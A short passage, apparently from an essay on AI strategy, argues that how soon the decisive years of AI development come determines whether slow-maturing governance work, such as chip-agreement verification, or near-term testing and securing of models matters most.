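A long delay would change who has the most influence. If the decisive years are in the 2060s, people working then will know far more about the AI they face, and detailed plans from the 2020s may be useless to them. Work that takes decades to mature, such as building trust between governments and developing ways to verify an agreement on computer chips, would keep more of its value. If the decisive years fall within the next decade, that work may be too slow, and testing and securing the models that companies are about to release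 should come first.
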